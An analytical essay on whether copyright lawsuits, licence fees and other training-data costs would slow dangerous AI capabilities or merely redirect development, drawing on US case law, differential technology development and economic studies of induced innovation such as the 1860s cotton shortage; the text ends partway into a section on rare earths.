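# Do Data Licensing and Other Input Costs Slow Dangerous AI Capabilities or Only Redirect Them?

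## What training data costs, and what it would mean to steer AI with those costs

AI developers build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by running huge amounts of text, computer code and scientific writing through a learning algorithm. Authors, publishers and other rights holders own the copyright in much of that material. For years developers copied most of it without asking or paying. Since 2023 rights holders have filed dozens of lawsuits, sold licences and blocked the programs that collect web pages, and training data now costs more as a result. A data cost, broadly, is anything that makes training data more expensive or harder to get.

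People who worry about the risks of AI disagree about the effect of data costs. Some hope these costs will slow the development of dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others expect developers to work around the costs by using machine-written text, more computing power or better algorithms, or by moving to a more lenient country. A third group thinks copyright is the wrong tool and that only limits on hazardous data could steer the technology.

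### How a language model uses data

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer splits text into tokens, units that average somewhat less than an English word. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually followed would get a slightly higher probability next time. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and about 0.11 for 90 percent.

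This process needs no labelling, because ordinary prose supplies both the question and the answer. Developers therefore want a lot of prose, and they can use a gardening column as well as a virology paper. Researchers summarise the gains from larger models and more data in scaling laws, fitted formulas that give a model's prediction error from its size and the amount of training data.

Later training uses different data and less of it. Developers show the model worked examples, have people rate its answers, and train it by trial and error (reinforcement learning) on problems whose answers a program can check. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, note that these later stages need far less computing than pretraining, and that data still shapes a model's output after training, through users' prompts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language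 Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes a growing role for learning that happens when people query the model.

Much of this later data does not exist until a developer pays for it, so no publisher could license it. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) gives the example of Mercor, which hires specialists to write training material for AI laboratories and has annualized revenue of $450 million. Developers also use models to make their own data. They train on data that a model has written or rewritten (synthetic data), and they train one model on the outputs of another (distillation). So a rise in the price of published text mostly affects pretraining and has much less effect on later stages.

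Data is also only one thing a developer buys. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write AI production as

Y = f(K, L, D, A)

where Y is output, K is capital (chips and data centres above all), L is labour, D is data and A is technology, including better algorithms. They deliberately leave the form of f open. For anyone who wants to know what a data cost will do, though, the form of f is most of the question, and economists would ask first about the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose data becomes 10 percent dearer relative to computing. With an elasticity of 2, developers cut their use of data relative to computing by roughly 20 percent, and data takes a smaller share of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.5 they cut it by only about 5 percent, and data takes a larger share. Economists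 call inputs substitutes when the figure is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas see signs that data and computing power are complements, and also signs that they are substitutes. The best models need huge amounts of both, which suggests they are complements. But firms can use computing power to generate synthetic data, which suggests they are substitutes, at least until firms need rare cases or unfamiliar subjects that only real data covers. Nobody has established how large the elasticity of substitution is or how it differs from one subject to another.

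### Prices and prohibitions

A licence fee is the simplest data cost, and it works as a price because any developer who pays it gets the data. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, the publisher HarperCollins has licensed books at $5,000 a title, and OpenAI agreed to pay the newspaper group News Corp more than $250 million over five years. An exclusive licence amounts to a prohibition for every developer except the buyer. Cooper and colleagues worry that the big AI companies are keeping content from other developers in this way, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who catalogued deals from 2020 to 2025, found that most licences are non-exclusive. Their catalogue is the more direct evidence, although it rests on public announcements and most deals stay private.

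Damages are a price too, but a court sets them after the developer has used the data. A court can also order the developer to stop using the data or to destroy its copies. That order is a prohibition until the rights holder agrees to lift it, usually for money.

Legal uncertainty is harder to classify, because it can be a cost to a large developer and in effect a ban on a small one. A rich developer can budget for a possible lawsuit by multiplying the chance of losing by the likely damages and adding legal fees. Those fees alone may put a small firm out of business. The standard example is Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search engine partly on material from its rival Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the litigation, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training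 Lawsuit* (2026) recounts. Ross lost on appeal in September 2026, but a win would have come five years too late to save the product. Cooper and colleagues argue that unclear law therefore favours companies with big legal teams.

Website owners can opt out of crawling by posting a short file, usually named robots.txt, that asks crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away. The file is only a request and doesn't block crawlers by itself. An opt-out has legal force in the European Union, but its standing in the United States is less certain, and Cooper and colleagues report that the bots that fetch pages for chatbots in real time increasingly ignore such requests. Publishers have responded with technical barriers. A barrier that works is a real prohibition, though often a temporary one, because an owner who can keep crawlers out can also sell access.

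The last cost is clearing rights, which means finding out who owns a piece of text and on what terms others may use it. An audit that Cooper and colleagues cite found missing, wrong or ambiguous licence information for about 65 percent of the datasets in public AI repositories. In LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions from across the web, fewer than one item in a thousand carries any licence information. Checking takes staff time, which a developer can pay for. But when nobody can identify the owner, the developer has no one to pay for the rights and must leave the item out to stay within the law.

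Each of these costs is a general charge, meaning that it falls on protected material whatever the subject, and this matters a great deal for safety. A licence for a cookbook works the same way as a licence for a microbiology textbook. A targeted restriction limits particular data because of the harmful ability it could teach, as would a rule keeping certain virus research out of training sets. Copyright is poorly suited to restricting data in this way, since it protects an author's wording but leaves anyone free to restate the facts.

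### The law in the United States as of December 2026

Whether American developers must pay for training data depends on fair use, the doctrine that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. Ohio State University Libraries' *fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update* (2026) notes that purpose and market effect have played a large role in the AI rulings. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, meaning it has a new purpose, and less likely if it replaces the original in the market.

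In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of Claude, that training on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them. He also ruled that downloading millions of books from pirate sites to build a library was not fair use. Anthropic settled, and Alsup's successor on the case approved the deal in July 2026. The settlement is for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 percent of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026).

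Anthropic paid that sum because of how it had obtained the books, not as a going rate for training on them. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer who bought print copies and scanned them would pay only for the books and the scanning. Cooper and colleagues take the ruling to cast doubt on how Anthropic could have built a lawful training library, but the finding about scanned print books removes much of that doubt. Because the parties settled, no appeals court has reviewed what Alsup said about training.

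Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by thirteen authors over the Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. But he wrote that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments", and indicated that training on protected books without permission would usually be unlawful. He preferred the argument of market dilution, that a model harms authors by making it possible to flood the market with competing books, even if those books copy none of the authors' text.

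The Kadrey authors have since asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his ruling to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. Meta also faces a trial over pirated books in a suit brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) gives the date as 3 May 2027.

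Only one federal appeals court has ruled on AI training so far, and it ruled for the rights holder. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used Thomson Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of points of law, to build a direct competitor with a very similar purpose. Ross's product found existing court opinions and did not write new text, and the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to try the court's reasoning in the pending suits almost immediately.

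The largest of those suits is The New York Times's case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. Other news publishers have joined, and together they assert rights in 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, but he had not ruled by early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department supports OpenAI and told the court in September that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". The Times said the department was siding with a handful of trillion-dollar companies (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*).

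The amount OpenAI might owe is very uncertain. US law sets minimum statutory damages of $750 per infringed work in ordinary cases, which comes to $8.1 billion for 10.8 million works. At the Bartz figure of $3,000 per work, the total would be $32.4 billion. If Stein finds that training is fair use, OpenAI may owe nothing for it. These estimates are crude, since Stein has already narrowed some claims and courts sometimes count many articles as a single work, but a developer planning its next model has to allow for something like that range.

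All these cases raise the question of whether a developer harms the market for a work by taking it for free when the publisher could have licensed it for training. Alsup and Chhabria both said no, because the publisher loses a fee only if it had a right to one, which is the point in dispute. The trial judge in the Ross case said yes, and counted harm to a potential market in data for training legal AI, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, has urged Stein to count such harm too, arguing that robust licensing markets now exist. If appeals courts accept that argument, every new licensing deal will strengthen the case for making the next developer pay, and developers could end up owing licence fees for most published text. If they reject it, developers may have to pay only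 the price of a lawful copy.

### Slowing, delaying and steering

The idea of steering technology by changing the order in which inventions arrive comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, he proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for instance, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors to come early and biological weapons to come as late as possible. He focused on order because he thought it unlikely that anyone could stop a useful technology permanently.

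Jonas Sandbrink and co-authors developed the idea in a 2022 paper, *Differential Technology Development*. They ask funders and governments to consider how technologies interact, and to change their relative timing so that risk-reducing ones come before risk-increasing ones. The risk-reducing ones include safety features for hazardous technologies, defences that limit the damage those technologies do, and substitutes that offer the same benefit at lower risk. A policy can serve differential development by speeding up protective technologies or by delaying dangerous ones.

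Higher data costs could only steer AI by delaying capabilities, so they steer AI away from danger only if they delay dangerous capabilities more than protective or harmless ones. If they delay a model's help with designing pathogens and its help with designing vaccines by a year each, they have slowed AI without steering it. If they delay the vaccine work longer, they have steered AI in the wrong direction.

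People often conflate three outcomes when they argue about data costs: a lasting slowdown, a delay followed by recovery, and a change of direction that leaves overall progress as fast as before. To see the difference, suppose that with free data, models would reach a first level of skill at both literary prose and coding in month 12, and a second level in month 36.

| Month of arrival | Prose, level 1 | Prose, level 2 | Coding, level 1 | Coding, level 2 |
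|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free data | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Lasting slowdown | 18 | 54 | 18 | 54 |
| Temporary delay | 18 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| Change of direction | 18 | 48 | 9 | 30 |

In the lasting slowdown, everything takes 50% longer, so the gap widens from 6 months to 18. In the temporary delay, developers lose six months while they look for substitutes, but they catch up by month 36. The adjustment delay is the time from the rise in cost until substitutes restore earlier performance. In the change of direction, developers shift effort from prose, which depends on licensed books, to coding, where they can generate and check their own exercises.

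Someone looking at these numbers in month 18 could not tell a lasting slowdown from a temporary delay, because the two rows are identical up to that point. Someone who tracked only prose would mistake the change of direction for a slowdown. That mistake could be serious, because coding skill is close to skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. A cost that pushed developers towards coding might bring a dangerous capability forward while AI fell behind on every measure of literary quality.

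A temporary delay can still be useful. In Sandbrink and co-authors' account, relative timing is what matters, and six months might be long enough to distribute a vaccine or repair widely used software. But the delay helps only if defenders can keep working in the meantime. If they rely on the same models, trained on the same more expensive text, their tools will also be six months late.

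## The view that dearer data slows AI

In 2022 a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI, asked whether the forum's members should fund artists' lawsuits against AI developers. The artists wanted developers to get their consent and pay them. If they won, the precedent would require developers to license their training data, and the cost would slow them down.

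Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the research programme AI Safety Camp, proposed a more ambitious version in 2023 in *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, posted on Manifund, a website where people pitch projects to donors. Ellen had already talked with the Authors Guild, the Concept Art Association and voice actors, and wanted to help them and others sue. The proposal put injunctions (court orders to stop doing something) ahead of licence fees, and described injunctions as "a time-tested method for restricting harmful corporate activity" that needs no new laws or international agreement. Ellen was asking for $40,000 to cover six months of pay, and so had a financial interest in the proposal. But Ellen also believes that people may never be able to control very advanced AI, which is a good reason to want it delayed by any lawful means.

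### From scarce text to slower models

People who hold this view argue that a model's performance depends on how much good text its developer can train it on, and that copyright covers much of that text. Getting permission from millions of owners takes time, and spending more money can't eliminate the delay. They say this gives safety researchers and legislators time to catch up.

Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argues for the first step in an article for the think tank CEPA. He says models improve when developers increase model size, data and computing together. If copyright makes large amounts of text unavailable, models will perform worse even if developers train them longer on the rest. Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, add that the datasets used to train leading models double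 in size about every seven months. They cite a forecast that developers will have used all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

These figures support the argument less than they seem to. If datasets double every seven months, a developer that loses half of the world's public text runs out of new text only seven months sooner. After that, it has half as much text as it would have had. How much this limits its models depends on the scaling laws and on how good the substitutes are.

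The step about permissions is stronger. Matthew Sag, a law professor who has long argued that training is fair use, points out that organisations like ASCAP, which licenses music for songwriters, can handle millions of rights, but he doesn't think such licensing can cover the billions of works in a training set. Hwang and Levine write that developers would first have to work out what each source contributes to a model, persuade very different creators to accept one price, and set up a central body to issue the licences. Samuelson (2024) notes in *How to Think About Remedies in the Generative AI Copyright Cases* that no existing body has permission from all the owners, so none could simply take on the job.

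A rich developer could shorten some of the delay by hiring more people. Suppose it needs ten million works, and a clerk takes half an hour to trace each work's owner and send an offer. That is 5 million hours, or 2,500 people working for a year. At $50 an hour it costs $250 million, which the largest companies could pay, and they could hire twice as many clerks to finish in half the time. But hiring more clerks can't make an owner answer a letter or agree to the terms. So the delay that money can't remove comes mostly from owners who don't reply or don't agree, and it matters only if the developer needs their works.

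The design of a licensing system therefore affects the pace of AI development more than its price does. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory licensing, similar to the system for playing music on the radio, to compensate creators (Zvi, in *OpenAI #11*). Under such a system, owners couldn't refuse and developers wouldn't have to find them before training, so creators would be paid and developers would lose almost no time. People who want to slow AI and people who want to pay artists can work together in court, but they may disagree once someone proposes a workable licence.

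Ellen writes that the delay would "give AI Safety researchers the time to catch up", or to find out that the problem has no solution. The proposal relies on an argument by the researcher Nate Soares that some safety work is serial, meaning each result depends on the one before. Hiring more people doesn't speed up this work much, so the only way to get more of it done before dangerous systems arrive is to have more years.

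### The same prediction from people who want fast AI

The view that licensing would slow AI is most common among people who think slowing it would be a disaster. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". It also complained that the European Union's opt-outs make the supply of data unpredictable, which it thinks hurts startups most.

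OpenAI was a defendant in several copyright suits at the time, so it had a strong incentive to make the consequences of losing sound enormous. In the same document, it also asked for more access to government data, which it said would be particularly important if copyright rules restricted what American companies can train on. A company that thought the race would be over wouldn't have much use for a fallback, so I think the request is a better guide than the slogan to what OpenAI expected.

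The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York Times case, is more careful. The department takes no position on whether developers could afford or organise licensing. It says a requirement to pay would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against competitors in countries that don't consistently respect US copyright. It also warns that only the largest technology companies might have the money for licences. The government has its own stake, since its stated policy is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and it wants to use AI for intelligence and weapons. Sag points out that Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the filing.

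Hwang and Levine take the strongest position, calling the lawsuits an existential threat to American AI companies. They consider licensing from every rights holder "a practical impossibility for even the largest and best-resourced companies", and expect developers to leave for countries with looser rules, such as Japan, Singapore and Israel. Hwang is general counsel of Substack, a publishing platform, and Levine works at FAI, a think tank that favours rapid technological progress.

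These predictions give advocates of slowing AI only partial support. Most of them are that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones, which could happen without AI as a whole slowing down much. If developers move to Singapore, as Hwang and Levine fear, they will continue the same work there. The predictions also come from people who benefit from making licensing sound ruinous. Mike Masnick, who shares their view of fair use, still calls the argument about China "pretty weak" in Techdirt's *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026).

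Rights holders have the opposite incentive and make the opposite prediction. A spokesperson for the Times told ABC News that AI and creators can both thrive, and that for this to happen AI companies "simply need to pay fairly" for content. If that is right, backing the newspaper is unlikely to slow AI, even if the newspaper wins.

### Why a court order could delay a developer when a fee would not

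A developer that owes a fee can pay it and carry on training the same day. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in the Bartz case was a payment of this kind. But a developer ordered to stop using a dataset has to find every copy, remove the forbidden works, replace them if it can, and retrain. If the training run takes three months, the order delays the developer by at least three months, however rich it is, though a developer already training a newer model on clean data may lose very little time.

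US courts can order both. Statutory damages start at $750 per work but can reach $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Samuelson thinks awards on that scale could bankrupt most generative AI companies, though perhaps not Alphabet, Meta or Microsoft.

A court may also order "the destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and of articles used to reproduce them, under the Copyright Act (FindLaw, *17 U.S.C. § 503*). The Times has asked for the destruction of all the GPT models and training sets that include its work. It is uncertain whether a model counts as an infringing copy, because models don't generally contain recognisable text from the works used to train them. Samuelson notes that courts have so far refused to treat a product as infringing just because someone infringed copyright while making it. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, finds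 it plausible that a model could count as an infringing copy if users can get it to reproduce protected text almost word for word.

Even then, the judge doesn't have to order destruction. Wilf-Townsend explains that courts apply the usual test for a permanent injunction. They ask whether the plaintiff has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate compensation, whether the balance of hardship favours an order, and whether the order would serve the public interest.

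It is hard to get a court to order a large language model destroyed under that test. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009 percent of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. A living author with a similar output would be asking a judge to destroy an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars over a tiny share of its training data. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a landowner who accidentally builds a few inches over the boundary. If the intrusion is small and removal would be expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land. They are much less forgiving of builders who knew they were crossing the boundary, which would count against an AI developer that knowingly used pirated books. A big publisher, or thousands of authors suing together, would also have a stronger claim than one author.

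The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has been tougher. Since its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, it has required several companies to delete any model derived "in whole or in part" from unlawfully obtained data. Those were privacy cases, mostly settled, so they are weak evidence of what a judge would do in a contested copyright suit.

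Courts have been reluctant so far. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to grant music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. Such an injunction applies while a case is pending, so it is the order most likely to arrive in time to matter. The Copyright Act allows destruction only as part of a final judgment. The Times has waited almost three years for a ruling on fair use, and by the time it wins an order, if it ever does, OpenAI will probably have moved on from the models in the original complaint. According to a commentary in Local News Matters, an order to destroy ChatGPT is extremely unlikely, and OpenAI might instead retrain without the Times's articles.

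Private plaintiffs can also agree not to enforce a deletion order in return for money. Wilf-Townsend expects the price to be very high, because the plaintiff can demand much of what the model is worth, but a developer that settles quickly loses no training time. EFF, a digital rights group that sides with the developers on fair use, suspects that most of the current suits are attempts to gain leverage in settlement talks. A regulator can't so easily sell an order, so its prohibitions are more likely to last. Anyone hoping to cause a lasting delay through private copyright suits would therefore need a plaintiff with a strong claim who refuses a very large settlement.

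### Objections in principle, and the replies

Some critics object to using copyright to slow AI. Masnick has argued against this since before the recent rulings, in Techdirt's *Stop Rushing To Copyright As A Tool*, where he compares training to reading a book and learning from it. The Justice Department says voters and their representatives should decide on any wholesale rewriting of copyright for AI. On this view, people worried about extinction should ask legislators for a law that addresses that risk.

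Supporters reply that the creators have a real grievance, and that people can support a sound claim without sharing the plaintiff's motives. A climate group that cares only about emissions might help villagers fight a coal plant because it would spoil their view. The comparison is fair ethically, but it also shows a weakness in the strategy. The villagers want the plant out of their valley, so a win at least forces the company to find a new site. Many creators would be content with payment, and a developer that pays them can build exactly the model it had planned.

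Another objection is that a precedent would bind everyone, including safety researchers. Masnick warns that a ruling against fair use would damage text and data mining for research. An academic who wants to train a small model to study deception, or to test the effect of leaving hazardous papers out of a training set, needs text but has no licensing budget. Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs* describes getting permission for millions of works as daunting for the richest companies and impossible for their smaller competitors. If so, the rule would most hinder the safety researchers whom the delay is supposed to help.

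The best reply is that judges decide fair use case by case, and the purpose of the use is one of the factors. A university that trains a model for research and never sells it has a stronger defence than OpenAI. But a researcher raises that defence only after being sued, and a cautious university may decide not to train the model rather than risk a lawsuit. Congress could exempt research, though a campaign that works through the courts can't count on that.

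Ellen admits that a badly prepared suit might also do harm by setting a precedent that makes it harder for others to sue. Something like this has already happened, since the Justice Department quotes the rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in support of OpenAI. Neither ruling binds Judge Stein, and the department rejects the part of *Kadrey* that favours authors, but developers can still draw on both.

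A commenter on Ellen's proposal argued that safety advocates had gained influence by building trust with AI companies, and that suing the companies would lose them that influence. Ellen answered that the influence was mostly gone already, because the companies had needed the safety community's money, recruits and ideas when they were small but no longer did. Neither offered much evidence, and which of them is right may vary from company to company.

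The most serious objection concerns how anyone would use the extra time. Ellen thinks that solving the control problem would take "a minimum of many decades" at the current pace, so a year's delay for clearing rights or retraining a model would barely help. Supporters can reply that a year might still be enough to pass a law, which could then provide the needed decades. This is a reasonable hope, but it makes the value of the lawsuits depend on somebody running a political campaign at the same time. It also changes which delays are most useful, because six months just before a vote in Congress could matter more than two years when no bill is under discussion, and plaintiffs have little control over when a court will rule.

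## The view that dearer data only redirects effort

While plaintiffs wait for courts to rule, developers can look for ways to need less of the disputed text. People who think data costs only redirect AI development expect this to work. They say a developer facing a big licensing bill will put more engineers on machine-written text, reinforcement learning, or getting more out of the text it already has, and that its models will end up about as capable as they would have been otherwise. The theory behind this view is much older than AI, and economists have tested it on industries that suddenly lost an important input.

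In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks gave the classic statement of what economists call induced innovation. He wrote that a change in the relative prices of inputs "is itself a spur to invention", especially to inventions that use less of whatever has become expensive. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes Hicks and collects historical examples. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Robert Allen has explained the spread of the spinning jenny in a similar way. It saved labour, so it was profitable in Britain, where wages were high, but less so in France and India.

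### What inventors work on when an input becomes scarce

Hicks's remark leaves open whether inventors will try to get more out of the scarce input or improve something else that can replace it. Acemoglu (2002) answers this in *Directed Technical Change* with a model in which profit-seeking inventors choose which of two inputs to make more productive.

Suppose the two inputs are text and computing, and text becomes scarce. Its price goes up, so a method that gets more out of each token is worth more per token. Acemoglu calls this the price effect. But developers now have fewer tokens to use the method on, which makes it worth less overall. This is the market size effect. The elasticity of substitution determines which effect is stronger. Acemoglu (2009), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides, gives the long-run result as a formula, which for text and computing would be

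N_T / N_C = k × (T / C)^(σ − 1)

Here T and C are the amounts of text and computing, N_T and N_C are the stocks of methods that make each one more productive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The constant k reflects how important each input is and how easy it is to invent methods for it.

Suppose the supply of text halves while computing stays the same. If σ is 2, the exponent is 1, so the ratio of text methods to computing methods also halves as inventors shift their effort from text to computing. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −0.5, and the ratio is multiplied by about 1.41. Inventors work harder on text in this case because computing can't easily replace it. The table gives the results for four elasticities, with every quantity starting at 1.

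| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price of text before inventors respond | Text methods relative to computing methods, long run | Relative price of text, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

These numbers are easiest to understand in terms of spending. When σ is 0.5, developers buy half as much text at four times the price, so they spend twice as much on it relative to computing. An invention that saves a tenth of the text is therefore worth twice as much as before. When σ is 2, they buy half as much text at 1.41 times the price, so relative spending falls by about 30 percent and inventors shift their effort to computing. When σ is 3, inventors shift so much effort away from text that it ends up cheaper than it was before the shortage.

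A licence fee differs slightly from this example because it sets the price of data and lets developers choose how much to buy, but the direction of the effect is the same.

People who say developers will switch to other inputs are assuming an elasticity above 1. If it is below 1, developers will still redirect their research, but towards getting more from the text they have, and they will keep paying more for that text.

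### Direction and pace

The formula gives a ratio, so it can't show whether overall progress speeds up, slows down or stays the same. The claim that data costs *only* redirect effort requires that overall progress doesn't slow down, and economic theory gives much less support for that.

The same slides give a formula in which long-run growth depends on the supply of both inputs. If text and computing start out equally important and half of the text disappears, Acemoglu's formula implies that the return on research falls by 25 percent with an elasticity of 2 and by about 31 percent with an elasticity of 0.5. Growth falls too, even after inventors have fully adjusted. In some later growth models, the shortage doesn't permanently lower the growth rate, but it leaves technology at a lower level than it would otherwise have reached.

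There is also reason to doubt that a shortage makes anyone better off. If developers were already using the mix of methods that suited them best, a small push towards a different mix can't raise what they would produce, net of the technology's cost, with the inputs they had before the shortage. Acemoglu shows that this holds in a competitive economy where each firm chooses its own technology. A shortage can bring real advances when the earlier mix was not the best one, for example because each firm's discoveries help others who don't pay for them, or because a single supplier sells the technology. Both conditions are plausible in AI, since laboratories learn from one another's published work and a few companies supply most of the leading models.

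Even then, Acemoglu finds that scarcity of an input speeds up technology only if better technology makes an extra unit of the input less valuable, and slows it down if better technology makes an extra unit more valuable. Suppose another billion tokens would raise a model's score on a test by 2 points with today's methods. If next year's methods reduce that gain to 1 point, they are replacing data, and a shortage of data gives developers more reason to invent them. If they raise the gain to 3 points, they work best with plenty of data, and a shortage gives developers less reason to invent them.

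AI research probably includes both kinds of method. A program that generates practice problems makes another page of human writing less valuable, while a larger model can usually learn more from the same extra page. Acemoglu also shows that scarcity can bring advances in some industries and hold others back. He thinks the machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may well have replaced labour in the required sense, but that this may no longer be true in industrial economies. So the theory gives good reason to expect a rise in data costs to redirect research, but it doesn't show whether AI as a whole would slow down.

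### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

In 1860, British mills got 77 percent of their cotton from the American South and 17 percent from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, published in *Econometrica* in 2015, studied how British inventors responded. The war provides an unusually clean test because it surprised the industry and the British government hardly intervened in the market.

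Mill owners turned to Indian cotton, which was difficult to use. Its seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and American saw gins, which remove seeds, tended to cut the fibres. The plants were leafy, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to make the bales heavier. The mills therefore needed better gins, better machines for loosening and cleaning packed cotton (openers and scutchers), and better carding machines, which clean it further before spinning.

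Hanlon used patent records to compare these three kinds of machine with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning cotton. Before the war, the three accounted for about 4 to 6 percent of the patents. Their share rose above 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863, and was back to 6 percent by 1867. Patents for the three roughly tripled relative to the other 19. Patents whose owners later paid a renewal fee, which suggests they were valuable, also increased, although that result is less certain statistically.

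The easiest inventions came first. Patents for carding machines rose earliest because an engineer could often improve an existing machine by changing a part. One large manufacturer, Dobson & Barlow, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines. Gin patents peaked later, in 1863 and 1864, because many were for completely new designs and British firms had little experience with gins. Dobson & Barlow had made no gins before the war and then went through four designs in four years.

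Hanlon checked whether the inventions worked by looking at how much raw cotton the mills wasted. Between 1860 and 1862, Indian cotton rose from 7 to 59 percent of the cotton British mills used, and waste rose sharply. If Indian cotton caused the whole increase, mills were wasting about 22 percent of it, compared with 9.6 percent of other cotton. By 1866 to 1868, they were wasting between 15.5 and 17.9 percent of Indian cotton, which was 19 to 30 percent less than before. The yarn made from 100 pounds of Indian cotton therefore rose from 78 pounds to between 82 and 84.5 pounds, still well short of the roughly 90 pounds made from other cotton.

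### The price rebound

Prices are separate evidence that the machines mattered. When one kind of cotton becomes much more plentiful relative to another, its relative price should fall. Indian cotton's did at first, and by early 1862 it was cheaper relative to American cotton than at any other time between 1855 and 1876. But its relative price began to rise in October 1862, was back at its pre-war level in 1863, and stayed at or above that level until the mid-1870s. This happened even though India's share of British imports had risen from 17 percent in 1860 to 74 percent in 1862 and remained high for years.

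Better machines would explain this, because they made Indian cotton more useful, so mill owners would pay more for it. But the war could have affected prices in other ways, so Hanlon used Brazilian and Egyptian cotton as controls. Both also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but each had supplied only about 3 percent of British imports before the war, too little to be worth designing machines for. If something other than invention had pushed up the price of Indian cotton, it should have pushed up the prices of these cottons too. Instead, their relative prices stayed low while they were relatively plentiful, except when Egyptian prices rose after poor harvests in the mid-1860s.

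Hanlon rules out another explanation for the higher price of Indian cotton, that its quality was improving, because the prices are for a fixed grade and a Bombay newspaper complained in 1862 that quality was getting worse. Better machinery could still explain the rebound even though it began before the best gins appeared. Many carding and opening patents already existed by October 1862, and merchants who could store cotton for up to a year had reason to pay more for it because they expected improvements soon.

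In Acemoglu's model, a full rebound like this needs an elasticity of substitution of at least about 2. An earlier study estimated the elasticity between Indian and American cotton at 1.96, but Hanlon thinks its method makes that figure too low. His own estimates are above 5.5 but imprecise. He also accepts that engineers may have improved the machines because they were making more of them, not because they had aimed their research at Indian cotton. This distinction matters less for predicting how developers would respond to expensive text than for economic theory, because under either explanation the shortage led to better ways of using the substitute.

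### China's limits on rare earths

Text may be harder to replace than American cotton was. If so, rare earths might be a better comparison. Manufacturers use these 17 elements in magnets, catalysts, lasers and screens, often in tiny amounts, but struggle to find replacements. For instance, no other known element could replace europium in the red phosphor of a monitor.

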